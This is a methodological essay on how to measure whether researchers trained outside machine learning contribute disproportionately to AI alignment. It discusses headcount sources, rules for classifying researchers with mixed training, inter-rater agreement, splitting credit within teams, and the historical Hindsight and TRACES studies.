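*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI safety research in 2025, compared with about 300 in a 2022 estimate. The new figure rests on informed guesses for 70 organisations, based on their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and research. The results are sorted by organisation and topic. Two organisations with about five researchers each are labelled "Interdisciplinary", but the label describes their research, not the researchers' training. The post gives closing dates for three organisations but does not track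 what their staff did next.

The numbers for earlier years are less reliable because the model uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. One commenter noticed that estimates for past years keep rising as the author finds people who were already working in the field then, and suggested that the current figure might be 50–100% too low. Better counting probably explains some of the apparent doubling since 2022.

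Missing half the field would distort the rate ratio only if the missing half had a different mix of disciplines. It may, because someone working alone on alignment in an economics department is harder to find through a list of safety organisations than an engineer at one of them.

Surveys could ask people about their training directly. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies (46%). It reported the respondents' highest degrees (40% bachelor's, 40% master's, 20% doctorates) but not their subjects. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently, and 68% had published alignment research. The share of all alumni still working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, to about 90%, if all of them were. A 2025 survey drew 123 replies, and MATS warns that the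 respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), from the software company AE Studio, reports on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the online forum LessWrong. More than 55% agreed to some extent that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. The report covers the respondents' personalities, politics and moral views in detail but doesn't break them down by field of training, so readers can't tell whether the people who wanted more disciplines came from those disciplines.

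Only about 40% of the respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Some also complained that the standards for who counts as an alignment researcher are ambiguous. This is a problem for calculating a base rate, because q is a fraction of a group with no agreed boundaries.

*How to become an AI safety researcher* uses interviews to describe the education and careers of eleven people. All of them had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics at university, most often computer science or maths. Three had dropped out of PhD programmes, and almost all the others had finished a PhD or were working on one. According to the post, the eleven are not a random sample, and survivorship bias may affect its lessons. One interviewee, Vael Gates, had a master's degree in psychology, had started a PhD in neuroscience and was working where AI safety meets social science.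 Gates asked not to be considered an AI safety researcher, so anyone counting researchers by discipline would have to decide whether to leave Gates out.

The best information on people who left the field comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Christopher Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. Clay estimates that about 80% still work in AI safety, but calls this a rough indication because it depended on quick judgements about what counts as safety work. The data also leaves out people who never mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field soon afterwards had less reason to mention it. Clay leaves open how academic background relates to the path people take through several fellowships, and offers the data to people who want to study it.

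MATS (2026) published by far the fullest records of failure, in a set of 31 analyses of several cohorts intended to improve its admissions. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, 804 reached the final stage, mentors ranked 189 and 126 received offers. A tally of disciplines needs totals like these as its denominator, but MATS breaks them down by the research track people applied for, such as theory or policy. The overview of the 31 analyses lists no result by field of study.

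It gives level of education instead, but even those figures are unreliable. In the table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the proportion of applicants with doctorates rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then falls to 8% in 2026, when the listed levels add up to only 75%, but the accompanying text describes a modest, gradual decline.

The nearest thing to a measure of discipline is a grade for how closely an applicant's research experience matches the projects they applied for. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, a language model scored applicants' research skills against a rubric, and the score counts in full if the experience is "Direct", at 85% if "Adjacent" and at 60% if "Distant". The grade doesn't measure whether someone is an insider or an outsider, since a physicist who had already done interpretability research might well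 be a direct match for an interpretability project, while a specialist in image recognition might not.

In the same analysis, mathematics scores helped predict which 65 of the 480 final-stage applicants the mentors would rank, but scores for machine-learning engineering did not. This is weak support for recruiting outsiders, because the applicants had already passed a screen that rewarded engineering skill, and being ranked is very different from contributing an important idea.

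Adding these sources together would also count some people more than once. Of Clay's 647 fellows, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. A total of several years' applications is a count of attempts, and one person may account for three or four of them.

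| Source | Field of training | People whose work failed | People who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | No | No | Only closed organisations |
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | No, only level of degree | Those with no publications, if they replied | Only if they replied |
| Berg and colleagues | Not reported | No | No |
| *How to become an AI safety researcher* | Yes, for eleven people | No | No |
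| Clay | Not analysed | No | Roughly, from LinkedIn |
| MATS analyses, 2026 | No result reported | Rejected applicants and fellows with no publications | Only through an alumni survey |

MATS comes closest to having the data that a rate ratio requires. Its publication records cover 382 fellows across nine cohorts, including 167 with no publication, and it also has mentors' ratings of fellows' performance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict those ratings from coding tests, education level and reviewers' scores, and accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort. Adding each fellow's main subject would allow a comparison of physicists, philosophers and computer scientists who all had the same opportunity. The comparison would be limited to publications and ratings, and to people whom one programme had chosen, but it would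 include fellows who did not succeed.

### Leech's estimate and the reply to it

Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) may be the closest anyone has come to a rate ratio for alignment, though it is about a different subject. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, had taken up AI safety partly because so few people worked on it. Leech suspected that they had overlooked academics whose research was relevant to safety even if they never used the word.

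Leech started from a headcount of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then estimated what fraction of their work would help with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced systems. The fraction included work on making AI more capable that also made current systems safer, and work aimed directly at the safety of current systems, but only as much of each as would carry over to advanced AI. Leech then discounted this academic work by 80%, treating a unit of it as a fifth as useful as a unit of research aimed explicitly at the long-term problem.

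The result came out large because even a small share of the work of so many academics adds up. If 1% of the work of 90,000 academics were relevant, to use an invented figure, that would equal the work of 900 people, or 180 after the discount. Leech put the number of researchers who had published in 2019 and appeared in a well-known review of AI safety work at about 110. Leech concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as that of the effective altruists, but warned against trusting the model's averages.

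An 80% discount is the same as a rate ratio of 0.2. Leech assumed that ratio without measuring it, then combined it with a headcount to calculate a share. A commenter called Buck replied with the reverse calculation, starting from a guess that the safety community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and inferring that the discount should be much larger than 80%. In the invented example, a 30% share for the equivalent of 900 academics, against 110 safety researchers, would imply a ratio of about 0.05, or a discount of 95%.

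To check the model, Leech listed nine academic contributions, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave, and AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. Leech then named two contributions from the safety community in 2019 that seemed more significant than any of the nine. One was Comprehensive AI Services, which describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent. The other was the idea of mesa-optimisers, trained models that come to pursue objectives of their own. Buck argued that if academia had produced nine things in two decades and the safety community had produced two better ones in the previous year, academics could hardly be as productive as Leech supposed.

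Leech answered that the nine were things that had come to mind, not a systematic list, and asked whether anyone knew of a review of alignment contributions. Nobody in the exchange produced one. Buck was right that the number of contributors is weak evidence of value. But nine contributions that one person happened to remember can't show that academics were unproductive, and the judgement that two ideas about a year old outweigh them might look different later.

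Another commenter objected to the headcount itself, comparing it to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. The disagreement is about whom to count. Leech's academics look unproductive if the count includes everyone whose work might have helped. If it includes only people who were trying to solve alignment, most of those academics are excluded and the few who remain look far more productive. Buck thought alignment needed focused attention and that people trying to do something else would rarely solve its core problems, while Leech had assumed that general AI research skills transfer fairly well.

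Settling that argument would still leave the question about disciplines open, because Leech compared academics with the safety community. The academics in the headcount were all computer scientists, so most of them would probably count as insiders by discipline. A philosopher at a safety organisation would belong to the safety community but be an outsider by discipline.

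## Assigning a discipline to people with mixed training and to large teams

Many of the people behind well-known alignment ideas are hard to assign to one discipline. Some took a first degree in one subject and a doctorate in another, some moved into machine learning after years in physics, and at least one has no degree. Defining an outsider as someone whose main training is in another discipline doesn't settle which training was the main one. Most of the ideas also came from teams, so anyone counting disciplines has to decide how to divide the credit.

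### Five rules for one person

A list-maker could classify people by their first degree, their highest degree, the field they had published in most before the contribution, their job at the time, or how they describe themselves. These rules give very different answers for five well-known researchers.

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on the 2017 paper that brought learning from human preferences to modern neural networks. Chris Olah works on interpretability. Jared Kaplan helped develop Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model evaluates answers against written principles. Stuart Russell worked on inverse reinforcement learning and co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

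Christiano has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a PhD in computer science, according to NIST (2024), the US standards agency. Amodei did a PhD in physics on the behaviour of neural circuits, then medical research at Stanford and then deep learning at Google, according to *Dario Amodei*, a profile from the Hertz Foundation, a charity that funds doctoral students. The profile doesn't give the subject of his first degree, but other biographies say it was physics. The Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan* lists a first degree in physics and mathematics, a PhD in physics and 15 years as a theoretical physicist. Russell took a physics degree at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Olah has no degree.

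| | First degree | Highest degree | Earlier publications | Job at the time | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Outsider | Depends on how theory counts | Depends on how theory counts | Insider | Insider |
| Amodei | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Insider | Insider |
| Olah | None | None | Insider | Insider | Insider |
| Kaplan | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Insider | Depends on the profile |
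| Russell | Outsider | Insider | Insider | Insider | Insider |
| Outsiders | 4 of 4 | 2 or 3 of 4 | 2 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 or 1 of 5 |

The publication column reflects the main field of each person's earlier research, not a count of papers.

The outsider share ranges from zero under the job rule to 100% under the first-degree rule, excluding Olah, whom that rule can't classify. Everyone except Olah changes category at least once. These careers are unusually mixed, and most lists would contain simpler ones. But suppose each of these five people produced one of the 20 invented entries, and the other 15, including 5 by outsiders, are classified the same way under every rule. The outsider share would still range from 25% under the job rule to 47% under the first-degree rule.

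Two of the rules have little to do with the argument over the value of outsiders. The first-degree rule makes Russell an outsider to a field he has worked in for four decades. The job rule instead makes a physicist an insider on the day an AI company hires them. A list made up entirely of former physicists' ideas could therefore show an outsider share of zero, which wouldn't help someone decide whether to hire more physicists.

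How people describe themselves depends on the audience. Amodei's website introduces him as the head of an AI company and mentions his doctorate in biophysics further down. Olah writes that he works on reverse engineering neural networks and names no discipline. For Kaplan and Russell, the table relies on profiles by institutions, and Kaplan's profiles emphasize different fields. The Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, describes him in *Jared Kaplan* as a physics professor who has worked on dark matter and quantum gravity, and doesn't mention AI. The Hertz Foundation describes him as the co-founder of an AI company.

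That leaves the highest degree and the publication record. Large studies tend to use publications, as Markus and colleagues did, because a computer can apply the rule to thousands of people. In *Adapting to LLMs*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 7,106 researchers who had written about large language models to the discipline that appeared most often in their publications from 2018 to 2022. They started by treating computer scientists as insiders, and counted 2,998 insiders and 4,108 outsiders. The largest group of outsiders published mainly in medicine.

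This method works worst for people who change fields, because they often change employers too. Xu and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database that is not very good at telling authors apart, so they tracked each researcher only within a single institution and accepted losing some data on people who moved. Amodei went from Princeton to Stanford, Google and OpenAI, so a program using their method could easily fail to link his physics papers to his machine learning papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex. Someone who used it to compile a list might miss Kaplan's recent work at Anthropic and find only his physics.

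The discipline assigned to a person also depends on which years are counted. Kaplan was mainly a physicist over his whole career before Constitutional AI, but in the last few of those years he worked on the language model GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow. Someone who counted only the previous five years might well classify him as a machine-learning researcher.

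### People who fit no rule well

A physicist who has an important idea after five years in machine learning will always count as an outsider by her highest degree, but probably as an insider by her recent publications. Both kinds of training may have helped, and it is hard to know whether someone with the same five years but no physics would have had the idea. Duede and Evans (2021) argue in *The Social Abduction of Science* that insider and outsider are relative roles, not types of person, and that an insider in one part of science can be a valuable outsider in another. If they are right, it may be a mistake to look for one permanent label for her.

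For people with mixed training, researchers can record both their degree and their years in machine learning, then check how much the outsider share depends on the number of years that makes someone an insider. Suppose 8 of the 20 entries in a tally came from outsiders, and 3 of those 8 came from people who had spent at least five years in machine learning. A five-year cut-off would reclassify those people as insiders and reduce the outsider share from 40% to 25%.

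The rate ratio may hardly change if the base rate follows the same rule. In the earlier example, 30 outsiders among 100 people gave a ratio of 1.56. Suppose 12 of those 30 had five years in machine learning. If the list-maker counts experienced outsiders as insiders both on the list and in the workforce, the ratio is 1.52. If the list-maker does so only on the list, the ratio falls to 0.78, and outsiders wrongly appear less productive than insiders.

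Olah can't be classified by his degree because he doesn't have one. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalls leaving university to support an acquaintance who was on trial and was later acquitted. He won a $100,000 fellowship and worked on 3D printing for about a year before switching to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, then treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah went on to spend two years as an intern at Google.

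Olah's main training was therefore in machine learning, and he is an insider under the definition used so far. A list-maker who goes strictly by degrees would have to drop him or call him an outsider, because he has no degree in machine learning. If he were one of the 12 insiders in the invented tally, dropping him would raise the outsider share from 40% to 42%, and calling him an outsider would raise it to 45%. The effect of one person is small, but Olah names Alec Radford as another researcher at a leading laboratory without a PhD. It is better to count informal training when someone has no relevant degree.

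Whether Christiano counts as an outsider depends on whether theoretical computer science is outside machine learning. NIST describes his doctorate as computer science. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds in its profile *Paul Christiano* that he was in Berkeley's theory group. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with him, calls the subject learning theory, and Christiano calls it statistical learning theory. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data, so its subject is machine learning, but its main method is proof rather than experiments on large neural networks.

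Whether a researcher counts as an outsider depends on why someone is asking. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that alignment will advance through experiments on real models might call a theorist an outsider, while someone who wants to know whether the field should recruit beyond computer science departments would call the same theorist an insider.

Xu and colleagues had to make this choice too. They narrowed their insiders from all computer scientists to people in artificial intelligence and language processing, and counted theorists as "outsiders within computer science". The two subfields accounted for 91% of their insiders. If the 2,998 insiders were all the computer scientists in the sample, the narrower rule would make about 270 more people outsiders and raise the outsider share from 58% to 62%. In a list of 20 people, reclassifying one theorist changes the share by 5 percentage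 points.

### Whether two readers agree

Two people can apply the same written rule and still assign the same person to different disciplines. Amodei's website gives his doctorate as biophysics, the Hertz Foundation gives it as physics, and Business Roundtable's *Dario Amodei*, from an association of American chief executives, gives it as biophysics and computational neuroscience. Readers sorting people only into insiders and outsiders would probably agree that he is an outsider by degree, but if they were counting physicists, biologists and neuroscientists separately, they could put him in any of the three groups. Anyone using a tally to argue for hiring physicists needs the finer classification.

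The usual check is to have two readers classify everyone independently and compare their answers before discussing them. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the readers did better than that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two readers classify the 20 people behind the invented entries, one per entry.

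| | Reader B: outsider | Reader B: insider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: outsider | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Reader A: insider | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The two readers agreed on 16 of the 20 people, or 80%. Each reader called 40% of the people outsiders. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said "outsider" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both "insider" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. With only 20 people, this estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

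Both readers would report an outsider share of 40%, even though they disagree about four people. Matching totals are therefore poor evidence that readers classify people the same way.

The correction for chance matters most when nearly everyone belongs to one group. If two readers each label one of the 20 people an outsider but choose different people, they agree on the other 18. That is 90% agreement, but kappa is about −0.05, because two readers who each picked one person at random would agree about as often.

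A high kappa shows that readers apply a rule consistently, but the rule can still be the wrong one. Two readers would rarely disagree about first degrees, and both would call Russell an outsider. Under the job rule, both would call all five researchers insiders. Observed and chance agreement would then both be 100%, so kappa would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Choosing the rule that produces the most agreement would probably favor facts that are easy to look up, even if they have little to do with where an idea came from.

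### Dividing credit within a team

Three influential papers show how much a count can depend on how it assigns disciplines to teams. They are now historical cases, but many people compiling a list would still include them.

Christiano, Leike and four colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers trained one network to predict which clip people would prefer, and another to act in ways that scored well on those predictions. They used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

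*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The paper has 20 authors. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which has 51 authors, replaced human judgements of harmfulness with judgements by a model guided by roughly ten written principles.

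A list-maker could divide the credit for such papers in at least five ways:

- Whole counting: every author gets one full credit.
- Equal fractions: the authors share one credit equally.
- First author: the person listed first gets all the credit.
- Stated contributions: credit follows what the authors report about who did what.
- Any outsider: the paper is an outsider entry if at least one author is an outsider.

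| | 2017 paper | InstructGPT | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits under whole counting | 6 | 20 | 51 |
| Each author's share under equal fractions | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| First author | Paul Christiano | Long Ouyang | Yuntao Bai |
| Stated contributions | None in the main text | Nine primary authors, two of them team leads | A separate section on contributions |
| An outsider by highest degree | Amodei | Amanda Askell, a philosopher | Amodei, Askell and Kaplan |

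Whole counting gives big teams far too much weight. In a list of only these three papers, Constitutional AI would supply 51 of the 77 credits, or 66%, so the list-maker would mostly be counting one company's staff rather than ideas.

Equal fractions avoid this by giving each paper the same total. Strauss and colleagues used them to compare institutions' research on AI safety and reliability. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half the paper and half its citations. The adjustment shrank their sample by about two fifths, because many co-authors worked at institutions outside the study. The same method works for disciplines, but it assumes that every author contributed equally, which is unlikely for a paper with 51 authors.

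Using the first author's discipline works well for some papers. Christiano is first on the 2017 paper, and METR reports that he led the research. The rule works badly for InstructGPT, where the two team leads, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, are listed last but are among the nine primary authors. Christiano is also a primary author, and he would receive no credit under the first-author rule, 5% if all 20 authors shared it equally, and 11% if only the primary authors did. Constitutional AI lists Kaplan last of 51 authors, but he is one of its two contacts for correspondence, and the Hertz Foundation says he helped to pioneer the method.

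Contribution statements, when they exist, are better evidence than the order of names. But authors write these statements themselves and may have negotiated the wording. People also describe the same work differently afterwards. NIST says that Christiano pioneered work on RLHF, while Amodei is described on his website as its co-inventor. Both can be true, but one list-maker might credit RLHF to a computer scientist and another to a computer scientist and a physicist.

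Author lists also omit people the work depended on. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, and contractors supplied much of the feedback for the 2017 paper. It is reasonable to leave them out of a list of who had the ideas, but not out of an account of whose skills made the methods work.

The rules for people and teams also interact. Suppose the four people on the 2017 paper besides Christiano and Amodei are insiders by highest degree. Under equal fractions, outsiders get 17% of the credit if theoretical computer science counts as part of machine learning, and 33% if it does not. Under the first-author rule, the same choice moves their credit from 0% to 100%, because Christiano is the first author. Under the any-outsider rule, they get 100% either way, because Amodei is on the team.

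### Why big teams almost always include an outsider

The any-outsider rule favours big teams for a simple reason. If each author has a chance p of being an outsider, independently of the others, the chance that a team of n authors includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Authors | Each has a 5% chance of being an outsider | Each has a 20% chance of being an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
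| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 51 | 93% | Almost 100% |

If each author has a 20% chance of being an outsider, a paper with 6 authors, like the 2017 one, has a 74% chance of including at least one outsider and so counting as an outsider entry. A paper with 51, like Constitutional AI, is nearly certain to count. If a field's teams grew from 6 authors to 51, outsiders would seem to be taking over even if they remained a fifth of the workforce.

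The error is much worse if someone then calculates a rate ratio. Imagine a field in which 20% of researchers are outsiders, everyone is equally productive, and every entry comes from six people who joined the team at random. The true ratio is 1. The any-outsider rule would give an outsider share of 74%, and with a base rate of 20%, the formula would give a ratio of about 11. The list-maker would wrongly conclude that outsiders were about eleven times as productive as insiders.

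Real teams do not form at random. Physicists may recruit other physicists, which puts more outsiders on some teams and fewer on others. If everyone on a team had the same training, a team of any size would have a 20% chance of including an outsider. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for real teams, though the rule still makes larger teams more likely to count as outsider teams, as long as some teams mix outsiders with insiders.

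The rule shows only how often influential work involved outsiders. It treats one outsider among 51 authors the same whether that person had the central idea or fixed the computing cluster.

### Skills that are useful only together

Equal fractions make most sense when each person's work could stand alone. If an economist and a machine-learning engineer each write half of a survey of alignment methods and one drops out, half of the survey remains.

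Suppose the economist and the engineer instead invent a training method that needs both the economist's incentive scheme and the engineer's code. The method is worth 10 on some scale of usefulness, and either part is worth nothing without the other. Equal fractions give each person 5, as they would for a survey worth 10, but here the full 10 would be lost if either person were missing.

The Shapley value, a more sophisticated formula from game theory, does not solve the problem. It averages what each person adds over every order in which the team could have formed. The first person to join adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each still gets 5. That may be a fair way to share a prize, but a funder who used it to estimate what the field would lose without the economist would get 5, when the actual loss is 10.

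Duede and Evans think that important hypotheses often depend on combinations like this. They describe an insider who knows a field well enough to notice when something should not be happening, and an outsider who knows a pattern from elsewhere that might explain it. Their example of the insider's half is Wilhelm Röntgen, who noticed a screen glowing near his equipment while studying cathode rays in 1895. Anyone could have seen the glow, but Röntgen knew that magnets and shielding should affect cathode rays, so he could tell that something else was responsible. He had no theory to explain the new rays and called them X-rays. Duede and Evans's essay argues for a theory and does not establish how often discoveries need both kinds of person. When a discovery does need both, giving each person half the credit shows little about what either could have done alone.

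Olah says many of his early contributions came from illustrating complicated ideas in machine learning. He did not consider himself exceptional at either drawing or machine learning, but thought he might for a while have been the best in the world at combining them. Counting him as half an illustrator and half a machine-learning researcher would miss the combination that made him useful.

The list-maker can instead give mixed teams their own category. If outsiders alone produced 4 of the 20 invented entries, insiders alone 11 and mixed teams 5, the shares are 20%, 55% and 25%. Readers can then see how much of the record depends on how they divide joint work.

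### Reporting every defensible coding

Since the choice of rule can change the outsider share this much, a list-maker should report the share under every reasonably defensible rule. The list-maker should classify people by at least their highest degree and their earlier publications, each with theoretical computer science counted first as inside machine learning and then as outside it. For a team, the list-maker should divide credit equally among its members, then by stated contributions (or give it to the first author if none are stated), and then give all of it to outsiders if the team has any, which sets an upper limit. Four ways of classifying people and three ways of dividing credit give 12 shares, which fit in a small table.

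The list-maker should choose the rules before counting, because with 12 results it is easy to find one that supports almost any view. Publishing each person's classification, the evidence for it, and the kappa between readers would let others try a rule that the list-maker left out. The any-outsider share should not go into a rate ratio.

If all 12 shares fall between 35% and 45%, disagreements about classification hardly matter. If they run from 15% to 75%, the list-maker should report that range and identify the choice that widened it most. Anyone claiming that outsiders produced most of the ideas on the list would need all 12 shares to be above 50%.

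## How far back to trace an idea: three earlier tallies that disagreed

Dividing credit for a paper among its authors leaves out everyone whose earlier work they used. To include those people, a list-maker has to choose a tracing window, which is how many years back from a finished method to trace its origins.

Policymakers have argued over this choice before. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, three American studies counted the origins of useful inventions to help settle how governments should fund research. They sorted contributions by kind of research, such as basic science or engineering, rather than by discipline, but the investigators faced the same decisions as someone compiling a tally for alignment. Their results differed widely, with one study crediting science with 9% of the contributions and another crediting about 70% to research with no practical aim.

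### Project Hindsight

In the 1960s the US Defense Department set up a study to find out whether its research spending was paying off, including whether it could cut its budget and rely on research that civilian agencies such as NASA were already funding. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, is the study's final report.

Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including ballistic missiles, sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Where they could, they compared each one with an older model that did the same job and looked for science or technology that the older model lacked. They asked the engineers who had used each new idea where it came from, then followed up the people and documents the engineers named until they reached the originator. They counted each new idea, together with the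 work that first tested it, as one event. The teams documented 710 events, which they thought were between a third and a half of those they could have found with more time.

They classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all the science came from people working on a recognised problem. Undirected research, done to extend knowledge without a particular use in mind, accounted for only about 2% of the science events, or one or two events.

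Hindsight also had a base rate, measured in money instead of people. From 1946 to 1963 the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally likely to produce something useful for weapons, roughly 40% of the useful knowledge should have come from outside the department, but the observed share was 5%. That gives a rate ratio of about 0.09, meaning a dollar spent outside the department produced about one eleventh as much useful knowledge as a dollar spent by it.

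The 5% depends on a generous definition of defence research. The department directly paid for 85% of the events. Defence companies paid for another 9%, which the investigators counted as indirect defence funding because the money came from earlier defence contracts. But the $6 billion of outside spending appears to include those companies' research budgets. If so, the calculation counts the companies' ideas as inside defence research but their spending as outside it. Counting both as outside raises the outside share to 15% and the ratio to about 0.29.

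Outside money still looks much less productive, but most of the people spending it were working on something else, as were most of the academics in Leech's headcount. The low ratio doesn't show that civilian researchers would have done badly if someone had asked them to work on missiles.

The investigators also compared the organisations that did the work and found almost no difference between them. Universities, companies and military laboratories each produced a share of events within a few percentage points of their share of the funding. Across the same 710 events, outsiders therefore look very unproductive if "outsider" is defined by who paid, but about as productive as anyone else if it is defined by where the researchers worked.

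### What the investigators left out

The teams had strict rules about when to stop. If the older model had used a cruder form of some technology, they traced it back only to when engineers developed that model. Otherwise they usually stopped at about 1945, although they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. For some of the equipment, the window was shorter than the 20 years people usually cite. Development of the Bullpup air-to-ground missile began in 1954, only nine years after the usual cut-off.

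A window of that length was bound to undercount undirected science. Results from work on a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon. Some results of undirected research took 20 years or more, so the window closed at about the time those results would have begun to appear.

The investigators wrote that undirected research had been "of immense value" on a scale of 50 years or more. They also noted that if they had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events. They therefore expected science to come out ahead over a much longer window.

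Counting every event equally also hid large differences in importance. The transistor counted as much as a better way of welding aluminium. The investigators defended this by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other components were still bulky and unreliable. This is the problem of skills that are useful only together, and equal weights are a reasonable answer to it within a single weapon. They work less well across many weapons, because the transistor changed nearly all electronics and the welding method did not. The investigators accepted that an event was worth more if several systems used it.

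They also studied only ideas that had ended up in working equipment. They said that failures were extremely difficult to define, and their best example was the Navaho missile. It never entered service, but the teams kept finding its developers' work on guidance, computers and rocket engines in later missiles, aircraft and submarines. A list of successful weapons would omit Navaho, even though many of the ideas developed for it succeeded.

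The method gave fairly consistent results. Two teams independently studied the Mark 46 torpedo, and one examined almost 40% more events than the other. The longer list contained about 90% of the events on the shorter one, and in both lists the events were split among funders and types of organisation in nearly the same proportions. But both teams followed the same rules, so their agreement does not show whether 1945 was the right year to stop tracing.

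### The reply from the National Science Foundation

Much of the research that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds is undirected, and its officials were unhappy that a draft of Hindsight's first report described the contribution of recent undirected science as "very small". The Defense Department changed the passage to say that recent science had contributed most when researchers had a practical aim. The NSF then commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968).

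It followed five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them. Some of the histories went back to the 1850s. About 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, meaning that the researchers wanted knowledge and had no particular application in mind.

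| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on older ones | 5 new civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | Usually about 1945, with some science from 1935 | 1850s |
| Latest events | During the system's development | When the innovation appeared |
| Basis for sorting events | Mainly the type of work | Mainly the researchers' purpose |
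| Main result | 9% science | About 70% nonmission research |

We can estimate how much of this disagreement comes from the window. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the research done for a specific application. Suppose 70 of 100 events were nonmission. A 20-year window would keep 21 of those 70 and between 19 and 30 of the others, depending on how many were late development work. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

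So the window matters a great deal, but it can't fully explain the disagreement. Even with Hindsight's window, nonmission research would have received about half the credit, while Hindsight's teams gave undirected research almost none.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Five to seven events, involving things like stronger steel, welding and propellant, were enough to produce a markedly better howitzer. The investigators compared the new howitzer with the old one, which excluded everything that had made howitzers possible. The first video recorder had no predecessor to compare it with, so its history included more of the underlying science.

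The two studies also stopped at different points. TRACES followed each history only until the innovation appeared, but Hindsight's teams included work done while engineers were developing the weapon. For the Minuteman II missile, 60% of the events happened after development had begun. This late work is more likely to be engineering than basic science, so including it lowers the share credited to science.

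Hindsight and TRACES also defined their categories differently, so two careful readers could agree about what a scientist did and still classify it differently. Suppose a chemist makes a new magnetic material out of curiosity, and an engineer later needs it for a radar. Hindsight's rules put the development of a needed material under technology. Under the rules of TRACES, the chemist's work could count as nonmission research because the chemist had no use in mind. Each group of TRACES researchers also classified the events in the innovation it was tracing, with less detailed instructions than Hindsight's teams had.

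Each sponsor got a result that supported its own way of funding research. The choice of cases, time window and definitions was enough to produce these results without anyone falsifying anything. Someone who already wants alignment to recruit more physicists, or fewer, has the same choices when tracing its ideas to disciplines.

### Whether twenty years was too short

Later defenders of the 20-year window reasonably argue that if the cut-off had removed many important events, the count might be expected to stay high, or even rise, towards the edge of the window. Instead, events became rarer going back more than about five years before a system's development. They also think that engineering produces most improvements to established technologies, so a short window suits weapons that already exist in some form.

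The second point is stronger than the first. The teams relied partly on people's memories, which are worse for older work, and their rules often required them to stop tracing before they got back to 1945. Both would make early events look rare. Finding few events near the cut-off also doesn't rule out a cluster before it, and nonmission events in TRACES were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

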